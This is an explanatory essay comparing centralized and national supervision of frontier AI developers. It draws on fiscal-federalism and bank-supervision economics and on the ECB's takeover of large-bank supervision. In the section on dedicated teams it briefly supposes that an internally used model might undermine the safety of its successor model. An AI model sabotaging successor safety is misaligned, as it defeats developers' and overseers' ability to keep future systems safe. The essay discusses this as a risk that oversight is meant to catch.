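# Centralized versus national supervision of frontier AI developers

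## What supervision is and which level of government can do it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments have begun to oversee these companies but disagree about which level of government should do it. In a union or federation, supervision can be assigned to a central body, such as the European Commission or a US federal agency, or to each member state's own authorities. A central body can pool scarce specialists and hold every firm to one standard. Member states' authorities may know more about local conditions, answer more directly to the people affected, and supply staff that the central body lacks. The euro area faced the same choice over its largest banks, and in 2014 it moved their supervision to the European Central Bank (ECB).

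The EU has centralized AI supervision the most. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The US Congress is debating preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In September, Stan described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford had counted three serious frontier bills, none of which would displace stronger state laws (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

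### Information and discretion

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as having two parts, both with roots in bank oversight. First, officials can routinely obtain non-public information from a firm without opening an investigation. They read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. Second, they have discretion over how to respond to what they learn, from giving informal advice to ordering a product delayed. The two parts depend on each other. Broad access already involves judgement because officials must choose which documents to demand, and without the power to act, they could see a failure coming and do nothing about it.

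Other kinds of regulation work at fixed moments. A legislature decides in advance what every firm must do, and its rules stay the same until somebody amends them. A licensing authority decides once, before the firm goes ahead. For example, the MONITOR Act, one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A prosecutor acts afterwards and has to prove a breach in court. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, relied heavily on lawsuits. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers would have filed safety plans, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's breach of duty led to mass casualties or losses above $500 million.

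A supervisor works between those moments, though the division isn't strict. Wills's own scheme starts with something close to a licence. A statute would forbid companies from training a model above some amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision, and in extreme cases the supervisor could revoke a company's permission.

Wills doesn't recommend supervision for every industry. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the fuller version of the argument, sets three conditions: no other kind of regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision can reach the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three, because the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so governments need early warning more than detailed prohibitions. But the third condition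 depends partly on who supervises, since an authority with three employees would fail it whatever its legal powers.

### An ordinary month

A team of officials supervising one frontier developer would spend most of each month reading. The developer would send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and the team would look for changes since the previous reports. Michael Bennett explains in an essay on supervising AI companies that the largest banking firms file some reports daily, and that bank supervisors spend most of their time reviewing what firms submit.

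The team then asks about the company's claims. If the company reports that a new model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, the team might ask for the test logs, talk to the engineers who ran the test, or ask a manager why the company trusts the result. If the answers are inadequate, the team can try to repeat the test. It may want the model's written-out reasoning for this, or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

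Finally, the team may ask for changes, usually informally, such as tighter security around the model or another round of tests before the company's own staff start to use it. Wills expects the early work to be mild, chiefly sharing one developer's good safety practices with the others, with delays and forced modifications reserved for serious risks. The team would also learn about models unknown to the public, including ones that a company uses only internally.

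Supervisors could not rely on reports alone. The EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Yet, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia. This may be partly because the law does not make clear which incidents must be reported. Officials who can question a company do not have to wait for its lawyers to decide what counts as a serious incident.

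### Dedicated teams and what can go wrong with them

Bennett thinks oversight of AI companies should be continuous, with information flowing all year and not only at a launch or an annual inspection, and dedicated, with a team that stays with one company long enough to learn its technology, culture and people. This doesn't require the on-site inspectors people tend to picture, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

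The argument for doing the same with AI is mostly about timing. Developers concentrate their safety testing around the release of new models, but some of the worst risks could arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model in its own research. The model might undermine the safety of its successor, or somebody might steal it. An inspector who came only for launches would miss these risks. Companies can also learn to satisfy any fixed checklist, but they have a harder time preparing for officials who may ask about anything.

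All this is expensive, and governments can afford it only if there are few firms to watch, as there are now. Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number at five to ten. The simplest argument for a central supervisor is probably that 50 state teams, or 27 national teams in the EU, would far outnumber the companies they watched.

Bennett admits that the comparison with banks and reactors is weak in one respect, because those industries have widely accepted measures of risk and frontier AI has none. Bennett takes this as a further reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. But the lack of accepted measures is also an argument against flexible supervision, since a court or a parliament will find it hard to tell supervisors' good judgement from bad without them.

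Both advocates concede that supervision has dangers. The best known is capture, in which a supervisor gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. Companies can offer officials far higher salaries than the government pays, and officials who spend every week with a company's staff may come to see things the company's way. Outsiders may not notice capture because much of the work is confidential. A supervisor may also use its discretion arbitrarily, or leave companies unsure how to comply. Officials who hold a developer's secrets become a target for hackers. Politicians may keep adding duties until the supervisor loses sight of the most serious risks.

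Some of the remedies favour one level of government over the other. Wills suggests dividing supervision among several overlapping agencies because a company would struggle to win over all of them, which is a reason to keep local supervisors alongside a central one. Most of the rest favour central supervision. Wills also proposes examining a single issue across many companies at once, which only an authority that oversees all of them can easily do. Rotating officials between companies at least every five years is impossible for an authority that oversees only one. Adding authorities also increases the risk of leaks, since each one with a copy of a company's secrets is another place to steal them from. Bennett proposes that officials inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices without taking copies, which would reduce that risk at either level.

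### Four tasks

Supervision involves four tasks: writing rules, gathering information, examining firms and enforcing the rules. A country can assign these tasks to different levels of government. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes a similar distinction, listing standard-setting separately from registration and reporting. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, distinguishes the content of rules from the machinery that produces and applies them, such as a register of frontier models, and argues that most effort has gone into the content.

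The tasks of supervision require different things. Common rules are valuable because a developer sells much the same model everywhere. Information is fairly easy to share, since a company can send one report to several authorities. Examination requires people who are scarce and expensive to hire. Enforcement requires legal power over the company and a court that will uphold it.

American proposals divide the tasks in several ways. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have displaced state law on three specific functions and left states free to regulate how companies deploy their models, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a group of federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, and that a separate team of federal examiners work inside the companies to check those safeguards. Federal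 and state governments can also both write rules. A federal floor lets states demand more than the federal minimum, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. Rep. Sara Jacobs presents the SAFE AI Act as a floor that lets states adopt stronger protections in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Dividing the tasks has a drawback, which shows most clearly when one body examines developers and another body, or none, enforces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective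 only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish evaluations on time.

### Five tests

People give five reasons why one level of government would do these tasks better than the other. Checking each reason requires evidence that an outsider could observe, because any authority will describe itself as expert and fair.

- Expertise is the ability to understand a developer's evidence and judge whether it holds up. The sign is that officials find a fault which the company had missed or kept quiet about.
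- Consistency means that similar firms get similar treatment wherever they operate. The sign is that two authorities looking at the same model reach the same answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan show how they might not. Laws often define a frontier model by the computing power that went into training it, but one state could count the computing power spent on generating artificial training data and another could leave it out, so that the law covered a model in one state and not in the next. Consistency is no virtue if the shared answer is wrong.
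- Local knowledge is what officials learn from being close to a company or to the people its products affect: the language, the courts, the former employee who is willing to talk. The sign is that a local authority contributes a fact that the central one lacked, and the fact changes the decision.
- Legitimacy is a supervisor's right to give orders, together with its answerability to the people who live with the results. The sign is that its decisions survive when companies challenge them in court.
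- Capacity is having enough staff, money and tools to do the work on time. The sign is that examinations finish before the model goes on sale. Headcount is a rougher guide: Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit a few days before its new powers began.

A supervisor can have expertise but lack capacity. A dozen excellent researchers may understand one model well and still have no time to examine the next.

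### Home and host

The word "national" is ambiguous in this debate because a national authority is the central one in the United States but a local one in the EU. If a developer based in California sells its model in Germany, California is its home and Germany is a host, a place where it only does business. California, the US federal government, Germany and the EU then each have some claim to oversee it.

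| | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Home side (United States) | A federal agency | A California authority |
| Host side (European Union) | The Commission's AI Office | A German authority |

A host jurisdiction can be in the same country as the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois, like California, have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. New York and Illinois are both host states for a company in San Francisco.

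Home authorities have easier access to the developer. Its offices, engineers and most of its documents are in California, which passed its own frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out that law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A host authority has fewer of the developer's people within reach, and its strongest lever is the threat to keep the product off its market. The EU divides the host's work between the EU and national levels. The AI Office enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities share in enforcing the AI Act as a whole (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). So the Californian developer answers to the AI Office for its model, while a German company that builds a chatbot on that model may answer to a German authority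 for the chatbot.

Harm can also occur in a place that belongs to neither side. In the Australian breach that LawAI discusses, the developer was Californian, the breach was in Australia, and the open question was whether the company had told regulators in Brussels. Economists call harm or benefit that falls outside a supervisor's jurisdiction a spillover. A home authority that answers only to its own voters has less reason to spend money preventing harm elsewhere.

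## What economic theory predicts

Economists were studying the choice between local and central government long before AI companies were supervised. The older work covers local taxes and services, and the newer work covers banks, much of it in response to the euro area's 2012 decision to pool bank supervision. Most of the arguments depend on how much the local authority knows that the central one doesn't, and on how much of the harm falls outside the local authority's borders.

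### Knowledge, spillovers, competition and capture

Hayek made the best-known case for deciding locally in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for instance, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Nobody can pass such facts to a central board as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

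Hayek was arguing against central planning of a whole economy, and his argument is weaker when applied to supervision. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and judging whether a test of an AI model holds up is largely a scientific question. He also thought that people with local knowledge need to know how their decisions affect everyone else, and in a market prices supply that information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without learning why. Supervisors have no such price to go by when, for example, an official in California has to judge how much damage a model might do in Germany.

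According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, Wallace Oates's 1972 theory of federalism weighed two inefficiencies against each other. A central government gives every locality the same level of a service, though their needs differ. Local governments can match the service to local needs, but they ignore costs and benefits that cross their borders. Without such spillovers, decentralization is better, a result economists call the decentralization theorem.

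The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a central authority treats all places the same. Critics have found this unconvincing, since a central authority can often treat places differently. Bigger spillovers also do not always favour central control. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that if local governments would spend more on a service than the central government would, a rise in spillovers can benefit residents more under local control.

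*The architecture of supervision*, a 2019 ECB discussion paper by Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, explains how Beck and Wagner applied a similar trade-off to banks in 2016. In Beck and Wagner's model, a central supervisor takes cross-border harm into account but holds every country to one standard, even though a bank failure costs some countries more than others. Central supervision is better when the cross-border harm is large relative to those differences.

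Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that competition between jurisdictions improves public services, because people can move to the town whose taxes and services suit them. The argument depends on there being many towns, residents who know what each town offers, and services that don't affect people outside the town. In AI supervision, the company moves while the people at risk mostly stay where they are. A country that wanted to attract a developer could offer lenient supervision and leave other countries to bear much of the risk.

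A supervisor may also become lenient without anyone planning it. In George Stigler's 1971 theory of capture, a few companies with a great deal at stake work harder to influence officials than millions of people with a little at stake each. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, expect the risk of capture to be greatest for large banks under a nearby supervisor, and their German data fit this. But theory doesn't settle whether national or central supervisors are easier to capture. Boyer and Ponce (2012), whose model Colliard (2017) cites in *Optimal Supervisory Architecture and Financial Integration in a Banking Union*, warn that one central supervisor may resist lobbying less well than several separate ones. Wills's proposal for overlapping AI agencies rests on much the same idea.

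### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how knowledge and spillovers interact. Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous. Releasing any model brings the developer's home jurisdiction a benefit of 5, and releasing a dangerous one causes worldwide harm of 100. A local supervisor, close to the company, detects 90% of dangerous models. A central supervisor, further away, detects only 60% but counts harm in every jurisdiction. Neither mistakes a safe model for a dangerous one.

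In this example, ten of 100 models are dangerous and the home jurisdiction bears 20% of the harm. A dangerous release does 20 in harm to that jurisdiction and earns it only 5, so its supervisor blocks the nine dangerous models it detects. The other 91 models earn 455, and the dangerous one it misses does 100 in total harm, which leaves 355, or 3.55 per model. The central supervisor blocks six dangerous models and misses four. The 94 models it allows earn 470 and do 400 in harm, which leaves 70, or 0.7 per model.

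If the home jurisdiction bears only 4% of the harm, a dangerous release earns it 5 and does it 4 in harm, so a local supervisor that considers only its own jurisdiction blocks nothing. The 100 models then earn 500 and the ten dangerous ones do 1,000 in harm in total, a net loss of 5 per model.

| Who decides | Share of harm it counts | Dangerous models blocked | Expected total per model |
|---|---|---|---|
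| Local supervisor | 20% | 9 of 10 | 3.55 |
| Central supervisor | 100% | 6 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Local supervisor | 4% | None | −5 |

The local supervisor starts blocking dangerous models when its jurisdiction bears 5% of the harm, because at that share the jurisdiction's losses equal its earnings. Below 5%, the local supervisor's skill at detection makes no difference, because it would allow even the dangerous models it detected. The central supervisor's skill matters at any share, and each extra ten percentage points of detection add 0.95 to the total. It has to detect about 53% of dangerous models to do better than a flat ban on releases, which would earn nothing and cause no harm.

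A host jurisdiction has the opposite bias. In this example it earns nothing from a release and bears some of the harm, so it would rather block every model, including the 90 safe ones. Ampudia and colleagues describe a similar pattern in banking. Tough supervision usually helps a bank's creditors and hurts its shareholders, so a national supervisor may be too lenient with a bank that has foreign creditors and too tough on one that has foreign shareholders.

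### Why a local supervisor might keep quiet

One remedy is to let the local supervisor inspect and the central supervisor decide. If the local supervisor reported everything it found, the total would be 3.55 regardless of its share of the harm.

If the home jurisdiction bears only 4% of the harm, its national supervisor has a reason not to report dangerous models. Each one that the central supervisor blocks costs the home jurisdiction 5 in lost earnings and saves it 4 in harm. Over 100 models, nine honest reports would leave the home jurisdiction 9 worse off. If the national supervisor reported none of the nine, and the central supervisor had no other source of information, the world as a whole would be 855 worse off.

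A local supervisor that doesn't want to block any models can skip inspections rather than lie about the results, and this saves money if inspections cost anything at all. A milder version of the problem remains even at a 20% share. Blocking nine dangerous models is then worth 135 to the home jurisdiction and 855 to the world, so a local supervisor would refuse to spend 200 on inspections even though the benefit to the world would far exceed the cost.

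Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017), in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, analyse this reluctance to look. In their model, a central supervisor makes every decision about a bank but depends on local staff for information. Local staff truthfully report whatever they find, but they choose how hard to look. Banks take too much risk because depositors and taxpayers bear part of the losses. A supervisor that discovers a bank taking too much risk for its capital (its owners' money) can take the bank over. Takeovers have drawbacks, such as the loss of a national champion. The central supervisor sets a tougher standard than a local one would because it gives either less weight to these drawbacks or more weight to the harm from bank failures.

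The tougher standard gives local staff a reason to inspect less, because what they find may lead to takeovers they would rather avoid. It also gives them a reason to inspect more, because some banks that would have met the milder standard now give up on complying and hope not to be caught, and local staff do want to catch the worst of these. When the two supervisors nearly agree, the second effect is stronger, so local staff inspect more than they would if they were independent, and banks become safer. When the supervisors disagree strongly, local staff inspect less, sometimes not at all. If inspection stops, the central supervisor would do better to hand the decisions back to the local supervisor.

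In one of the paper's numerical examples, the central supervisor considers a takeover about half as costly as the local supervisor does. An independent local supervisor has a 4.1% chance of discovering what a given bank holds, and banks with capital below about 9% of their assets ignore its standard. When the central supervisor makes the decisions, the chance of discovery falls to 1.5% at best, and banks with capital below about 35% of their assets ignore the standard. On average, banks' investments become slightly riskier. The central supervisor still prefers this to giving up control, because the banks that comply meet a higher standard.

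The problem is worst where local supervisors are laxest, which is also where central supervision had looked most useful. In the worked example, paying the local supervisor slightly more than 1 for each dangerous model it reported would solve the problem. However, Colliard assumes that the law rules out such payments between supervisors, as is the case in real systems. Carletti and colleagues see organizational remedies in the euro area. ECB staff lead on-site inspections, officials of different nationalities rotate through the teams, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any bank.

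Rafael Repullo's 2018 model is more favourable to splitting the work. As Ampudia and colleagues describe it, the local supervisor can learn about a bank at lower cost, and the central supervisor can close one at lower cost. If the local supervisor is badly biased and the central one can also obtain information at fairly low cost, the best arrangement is for local staff to gather information and the central supervisor to decide. Carletti and colleagues advise nearly the opposite for a large disagreement, probably because their central supervisor depends entirely on local staff for information, while Repullo's can gather it directly.

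### How firms respond

Colliard assumes that the central supervisor can inspect banks itself and asks how a bank would react. In this model, a supervisor that finds a bank's loans in trouble has to choose between selling them early and letting them run. The local supervisor is more lenient because it ignores foreign creditors.

To illustrate Colliard's formula with invented figures, suppose a bank has lent 100, half of it borrowed from foreigners at 5% interest. The supervisor can sell the loans now for 60 or let the bank keep them. If the bank keeps them, they will be worth 120 in total if they succeed and nothing if they fail. A central supervisor sells when the chance of success is below 60/120, or 50%. A local supervisor counts only the 30 that domestic creditors would get from a sale, and only 67.5 of the 120, because foreigners would get the other 52.5. It therefore sells only when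 the chance of success is below 44%. If foreigners had supplied 80 of the 100, the local supervisor's threshold would fall to 33%.

The bank can make inspections less informative by becoming more complex, lobbying the supervisor or offering jobs to its officials. It puts more effort into this when it expects the central supervisor, which is tougher. Central supervision therefore leads to better decisions after a successful inspection but makes a successful inspection less likely. Colliard shows that it can be best for the two levels to take turns inspecting, with the central supervisor inspecting more often when more of the harm would cross borders.

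Size and risk are common reasons for centralizing, but both are weak ones in this model. A bank's size increases the drawbacks of central supervision as well as the benefits. Risk matters less than it seems because local and central supervisors would both act against a bank in terrible condition and leave a sound one alone, so they disagree only about banks in between. A central supervisor that waits to take over until a bank does a lot of business across borders may never do so, since local supervision may be what keeps foreign creditors away.

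Firms can also change their structure in response to central supervision. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) studies a bank that can enter a foreign country through a subsidiary, which the host country supervises, or a branch, which the home country supervises. Under central supervision, one supervisor oversees both. This reduces the public cost of failures and monitoring if the bank keeps its structure. But if the bank responds by switching between a subsidiary and a branch, it always ends up with less monitoring than before.

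Less monitoring isn't always worse for society. In the model, turning a subsidiary into a branch reduces public costs and raises welfare, while turning a branch into a subsidiary has the opposite effects. If the bank closes its foreign unit altogether, welfare falls unless public money is very costly. Firms also don't always move away from a central supervisor. The Nordic bank Nordea turned its subsidiaries in Denmark, Finland and Norway into branches in January 2017, and later that year announced a plan to move its headquarters from Sweden to Finland, a move that put it under ECB supervision.

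### Banks and frontier developers

The bank models describe an industry with many firms. The ECB directly supervises about 130 banks, and national authorities supervise the rest, whereas estimates of the number of frontier developers run from three to ten. Ampudia and colleagues count economies of scale and the ability to compare firms among the advantages of a central supervisor. Both should matter more for AI, because most national authorities would have one developer to study or none. But when there are few firms, each one also matters more to its supervisor. A large bank's fees may cover much of its national supervisor's budget but only a small part of the ECB's. A central AI supervisor funded by fees from five developers could lose a substantial part of its income if one left.

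The location of the firms matters more. Every euro-area country had banks and a supervisor that knew them. Frontier developers cluster in California, so most EU countries and US states are only markets for them. The model of Carletti and colleagues would fit a US federal agency that relied on Californian inspectors. It fits the EU badly, because a Polish authority with no inspectors inside a Californian developer has little information to withhold from the AI Office. It may have evidence of harm in Poland, but it would want the AI Office to act on that. The competition between jurisdictions that Tiebout described is also hard to imagine when few places could host a frontier developer, though this gives California some protection against developers' threats to leave.

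It is much harder to predict where harm would occur for AI than for banks. A bank's losses follow its contracts, so a supervisor can look up how much it owes abroad, but there is no such record of where a dangerous model would do damage. If the harm fell in proportion to population, the United States would bear about 4% of it and California about 0.5%, and in the worked example neither would block a dangerous release. If it fell in proportion to economic output, the United States would bear about a quarter and would block the release, while California, at under 4%, still wouldn't. Real officials would presumably give some weight to harm elsewhere. But the bank models assume a central supervisor that counts all the harm, and neither a US agency nor the AI Office is accountable to the whole world.

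The size of the harm matters as well as its spread. If a dangerous release caused 10,000 in harm worldwide instead of 100, even a jurisdiction that bore 0.5% of it would lose 50 and gain only 5, so it would block the release. As with Colliard's failing banks, national and central supervisors would agree about the worst cases, provided that both recognized them. A central supervisor, which counts harm in every jurisdiction, adds most when a model could do serious damage, but mainly outside the national supervisor's jurisdiction.

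Oates's case for local control depends on preferences differing from place to place. Voters in different countries may well disagree about how a chatbot should talk to children, but they probably disagree much less about whether a model should help somebody build a biological weapon. A single standard therefore overrides few preferences on the gravest risks and more on everyday products. Colliard's result on size is also a reason for caution about laws that identify frontier models by computing power, because a model's size justifies central supervision only to the extent that larger models can do harm farther away.

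Developers may find it easier than banks to hide activity from supervisors, because a bank's borrowers have records of its loans, while a model used only inside a company may leave few traces outside it. Developers can also change, for instance, which of their companies is the legal provider of a model, where they train it, or whether they sell it in a particular market. A tougher supervisor gives them more reason to do all of this, whether it is national or centralized.

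Ampudia and colleagues describe local knowledge of a bank as knowledge of the local lending market, the bank's legal and managerial structure, and its products. In Europe, this information comes in different languages and under different national laws. Haselmann and colleagues found signs that the ECB had less information about German banks than the national supervisor. Much of the important information about a frontier model is easier to transfer. Test logs can be interpreted the same way in Brussels as in San Francisco, and reading them takes the kind of scientific knowledge that Hayek was willing to leave to experts. The worked example may therefore be wrong, in the case of AI, about which supervisor detects more. If a central body hired most of the few people able to examine these models, it might detect more than any local authority, which would then lose its main advantage.

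Some knowledge of a developer would still be local, such as which manager overrules the safety team or why an engineer has just resigned. Officials learn such things by being nearby, but they don't have to work for the local government. A study that Ampudia and colleagues cite found that when the US federal agency that supervises national banks closed some of its field offices, nearby banks took more risk, even though the same agency still supervised them. A federal AI supervisor could get much of the benefit of being local by opening an office in San Francisco.

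## How the ECB took over the supervision of large banks

Until November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks, and the 2008 financial crisis showed that this system could fail badly. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016), an audit of the system that replaced national supervision, banks had taken large risks with too little capital, and nobody identified the weaknesses early enough to fix them. National supervisors had very different legal powers, and problems in one country's banks quickly spread to others.

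By 2012, governments were especially worried about a vicious circle between banks and states. A government that bailed out its banks went deeper into debt, so it had to pay more to borrow and spent less on everything else. The economy then slowed, more loans went bad, and the banks needed help again. On 29 June 2012, European leaders announced a banking union to break this circle and to stop banks from moving their riskier business to countries with laxer rules. They planned central supervision, a common system for closing failing banks, and harmonized deposit insurance. Supervision came first, and the euro area still has no common deposit insurance, so a national scheme may have to pay out when a bank under central supervision fails.

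### What moved and what stayed national

The new system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), began on 4 November 2014. The ECB directly supervises only the banks that EU law classes as significant. According to Banco de España's *The banks supervised by the ECB under the SSM* and the Croatian National Bank's *What makes a bank a significant institution?* (2020), a bank is significant if it meets any one of five conditions:

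- Its total assets exceed €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed 20% of its home country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion.
- It is one of the three most significant banks in its country.
- Its assets exceed €5 billion, and more than 20% of its assets or liabilities are cross-border.
- It has asked for or received money from the euro area's rescue funds.

A bank that would be minor in Germany can therefore come under ECB supervision in Malta or Estonia. The ECB can also take over supervision of a bank that meets none of the conditions if it considers this necessary to apply high standards consistently. A similar reserve power would let an AI supervisor oversee a dangerous model that fell below a computing-power threshold.

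At the time of the 2016 audit, the ECB directly supervised 129 banking groups with more than €21 trillion in assets, and national authorities supervised about 3,200 smaller banks. The number under direct ECB supervision had fallen to 113 by January 2025, according to the ECB's annual report on supervision (2026). These banks hold almost 82% of banking assets in the 21 countries participating in 2025 (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026, *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*). The share was about the same in March 2023, when the ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* page listed 111 banks.

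National authorities still supervise the smaller banks, but the ECB oversees their work and decides on licences and major acquisitions for banks of every size. National authorities also remain responsible for consumer protection and checks on money laundering, so a large bank answers to the ECB for its capital and to a national authority for how it treats its customers. The EU similarly divides AI supervision between models and products.

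Countries outside the euro can join ECB supervision through an arrangement called close cooperation. Bulgaria did this from October 2020 until it adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. During that time, the ECB told the Bulgarian National Bank what to decide about the country's significant banks, and the Bulgarian National Bank issued the decisions. The ECB now issues decisions to Bulgarian banks directly and can lead inspections there.

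### Preparing for the handover

The ECB had little experience of supervising banks from day to day. Dietz, who trained German bank supervisors, wrote in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism*, published shortly after the handover, that this was less worrying than it first seemed, partly because the ECB was meant to complement national authorities rather than replace them.

Before the handover, the ECB examined the balance sheets of the banks it was about to supervise, to avoid inheriting bad assets that had built up under national supervision. In an asset quality review, it checked how banks had valued their loans and other assets. It also ran a stress test, which estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe downturn. The Court of Auditors couldn't judge how well the ECB had done this work, because the ECB withheld documents, including its guidelines for valuing collateral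 and its process for choosing which assets to check.

The ECB recruited well given how little time it had. It advertised 113 sets of vacancies and attracted 25,000 applicants. By the end of 2014 it had filled about 85% of the 1,073 posts approved for 2015, and a year later about 96%. The auditors compared a sample of new recruits' CVs with the job requirements and found they had the necessary skills. A central supervisor can evidently attract qualified people quickly, at least in a field where many people already do the work.

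The ECB's planning for staff was weaker. It based its numbers on how many people national authorities had used for similar tasks, and the auditors saw no sign that it had estimated how much extra work the new system would create. Four months after the system started, the ECB's two departments for direct supervision asked for 117 more posts. They could draw on national officials who already knew the banks. A central AI supervisor would have far fewer experienced officials to borrow, since most national authorities have never examined a frontier developer.

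### How the ECB reaches a decision

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team. An ECB official coordinates the team, and sub-coordinators from the national authorities organize the work of the national members. The team plans the year's checks, reads the bank's reports, meets its managers and requests inspections. It also assesses the bank's financial soundness in a regular review called the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, which can lead to a requirement to hold more capital. If the team reaches that conclusion, the decision goes through four steps:

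1. The team drafts a decision. The sub-coordinators give their own authorities a chance to comment, and the team can ask the ECB's lawyers and specialists for advice.
2. The members of the Supervisory Board have five working days to consider the draft before they approve it.
3. The bank has two weeks to respond.
4. The Board sends a final draft to the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body. The decision takes effect unless the Council objects within ten working days.

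This should take about five weeks, not counting the team's preparation. A decision that doesn't harm the bank requires no hearing and should take three weeks.

National officials take part at every level. The Bundesbank's *Single Supervisory Mechanism Banking supervision in the European Union* describes the Supervisory Board as the body in which the ECB and the national authorities make decisions together. In 2025 the Board had six members from the ECB, including the chair and vice-chair, and representatives from 21 countries. The Governing Council also includes the governors of the euro area's national central banks. These arrangements give national authorities a say in central decisions, but they also make the ECB less independent of those authorities than an outsider might suppose.

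The Governing Council can't examine most decisions closely. The Supervisory Board made 1,450 decisions in its first year, or about 28 a week, and 661 of them were about whether someone was fit to help run a bank. The Board's chair said publicly that the Council could not look into every detail and had to trust the Board.

A bank that disagrees with an ECB decision can take it to the Administrative Board of Review, a panel independent of the rest of the ECB, before or instead of going to court. The panel issued 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025. In 24 it backed the decision, in 12 it proposed changing the decision, withdrawing it or improving its reasoning, and in eight it found the request inadmissible. The ECB doesn't have to follow these opinions.

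### Who does the work

Most members of the joint teams work for national authorities. In March 2016, national authorities supplied the equivalent of 846 full-time staff and the ECB supplied 455. Teams for the largest and most complex banks averaged about 23 people from the bank's home authority, 9 from other national authorities and 12 from the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues explain that the mix depends on where the bank has subsidiaries, because each euro-area country with a subsidiary appoints members to the team. A German bank with subsidiaries in Spain and Italy therefore has a smaller share of German supervisors than a similar bank with subsidiaries in the United States.

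The ECB had little control over these national members. They answered to the ECB coordinator for the team's work, but their own authorities made decisions about their careers and could reassign them. The ECB could reject a nominee, but all 12 national authorities that responded to the auditors' questionnaire said it had never rejected one of theirs. As a safeguard, the coordinator was not supposed to come from the bank's home country, but 18 of 123 did.

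National authorities also sent fewer people than the ECB had planned for. The ECB wanted three national members for each of its own, which implied 1,209 national staff, but in January 2015 it had 801. Later that year, the Board's chair asked 12 authorities for more people, and only six agreed to the full request. Some national members of the Board said they had never promised a particular number and had only answered surveys about their current staffing. The chair noted in the letters that the SSM had only about 60% as much staff per bank for continuing supervision as US federal supervisors had.

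The shortage was worst in the smallest teams, some of which had fewer than two full-time national posts. Many of the banks they supervised were minor by euro-area standards but important to their own countries. A central supervisor that ranks firms by their importance to the whole union may give too little attention to a firm whose failure would mainly hurt one member state. The ECB could move such banks into a higher category, but it had rarely done so.

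National authorities dominated on-site inspections even more. ECB staff led 29 (12%) of the 235 inspections carried out between January and October 2015 and made up 8% of the inspectors. Carletti and colleagues saw ECB-led inspections as a safeguard, but it is weaker when the ECB leads so few. The joint teams requested 576 inspections for the year, and the ECB approved 250. Some of the other requests were unjustified, but the ECB or national authorities lacked the staff for the rest.

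Signs of the incentive problem that Carletti and colleagues modelled appeared in 2015, when national authorities became less willing to supply inspectors for work in other countries, partly because they had to cover the cost. In September the ECB agreed to pay for travel but not salaries. An internal ECB review also blamed a shortage of staff and the length of foreign inspections, so their reluctance is weak evidence that national authorities deliberately avoided looking for problems.

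### What it costs

The ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision in 2025, which it recovers from banks through fees. The fees total €690.0 million, or 0.16% of the paying banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. Staff costs rose by €30.4 million that year, partly because the ECB added posts for stress tests and for new duties on digital resilience. It also finished replacing outside consultants with its own staff for some inspections, but still spent €37.1 million on consultants.

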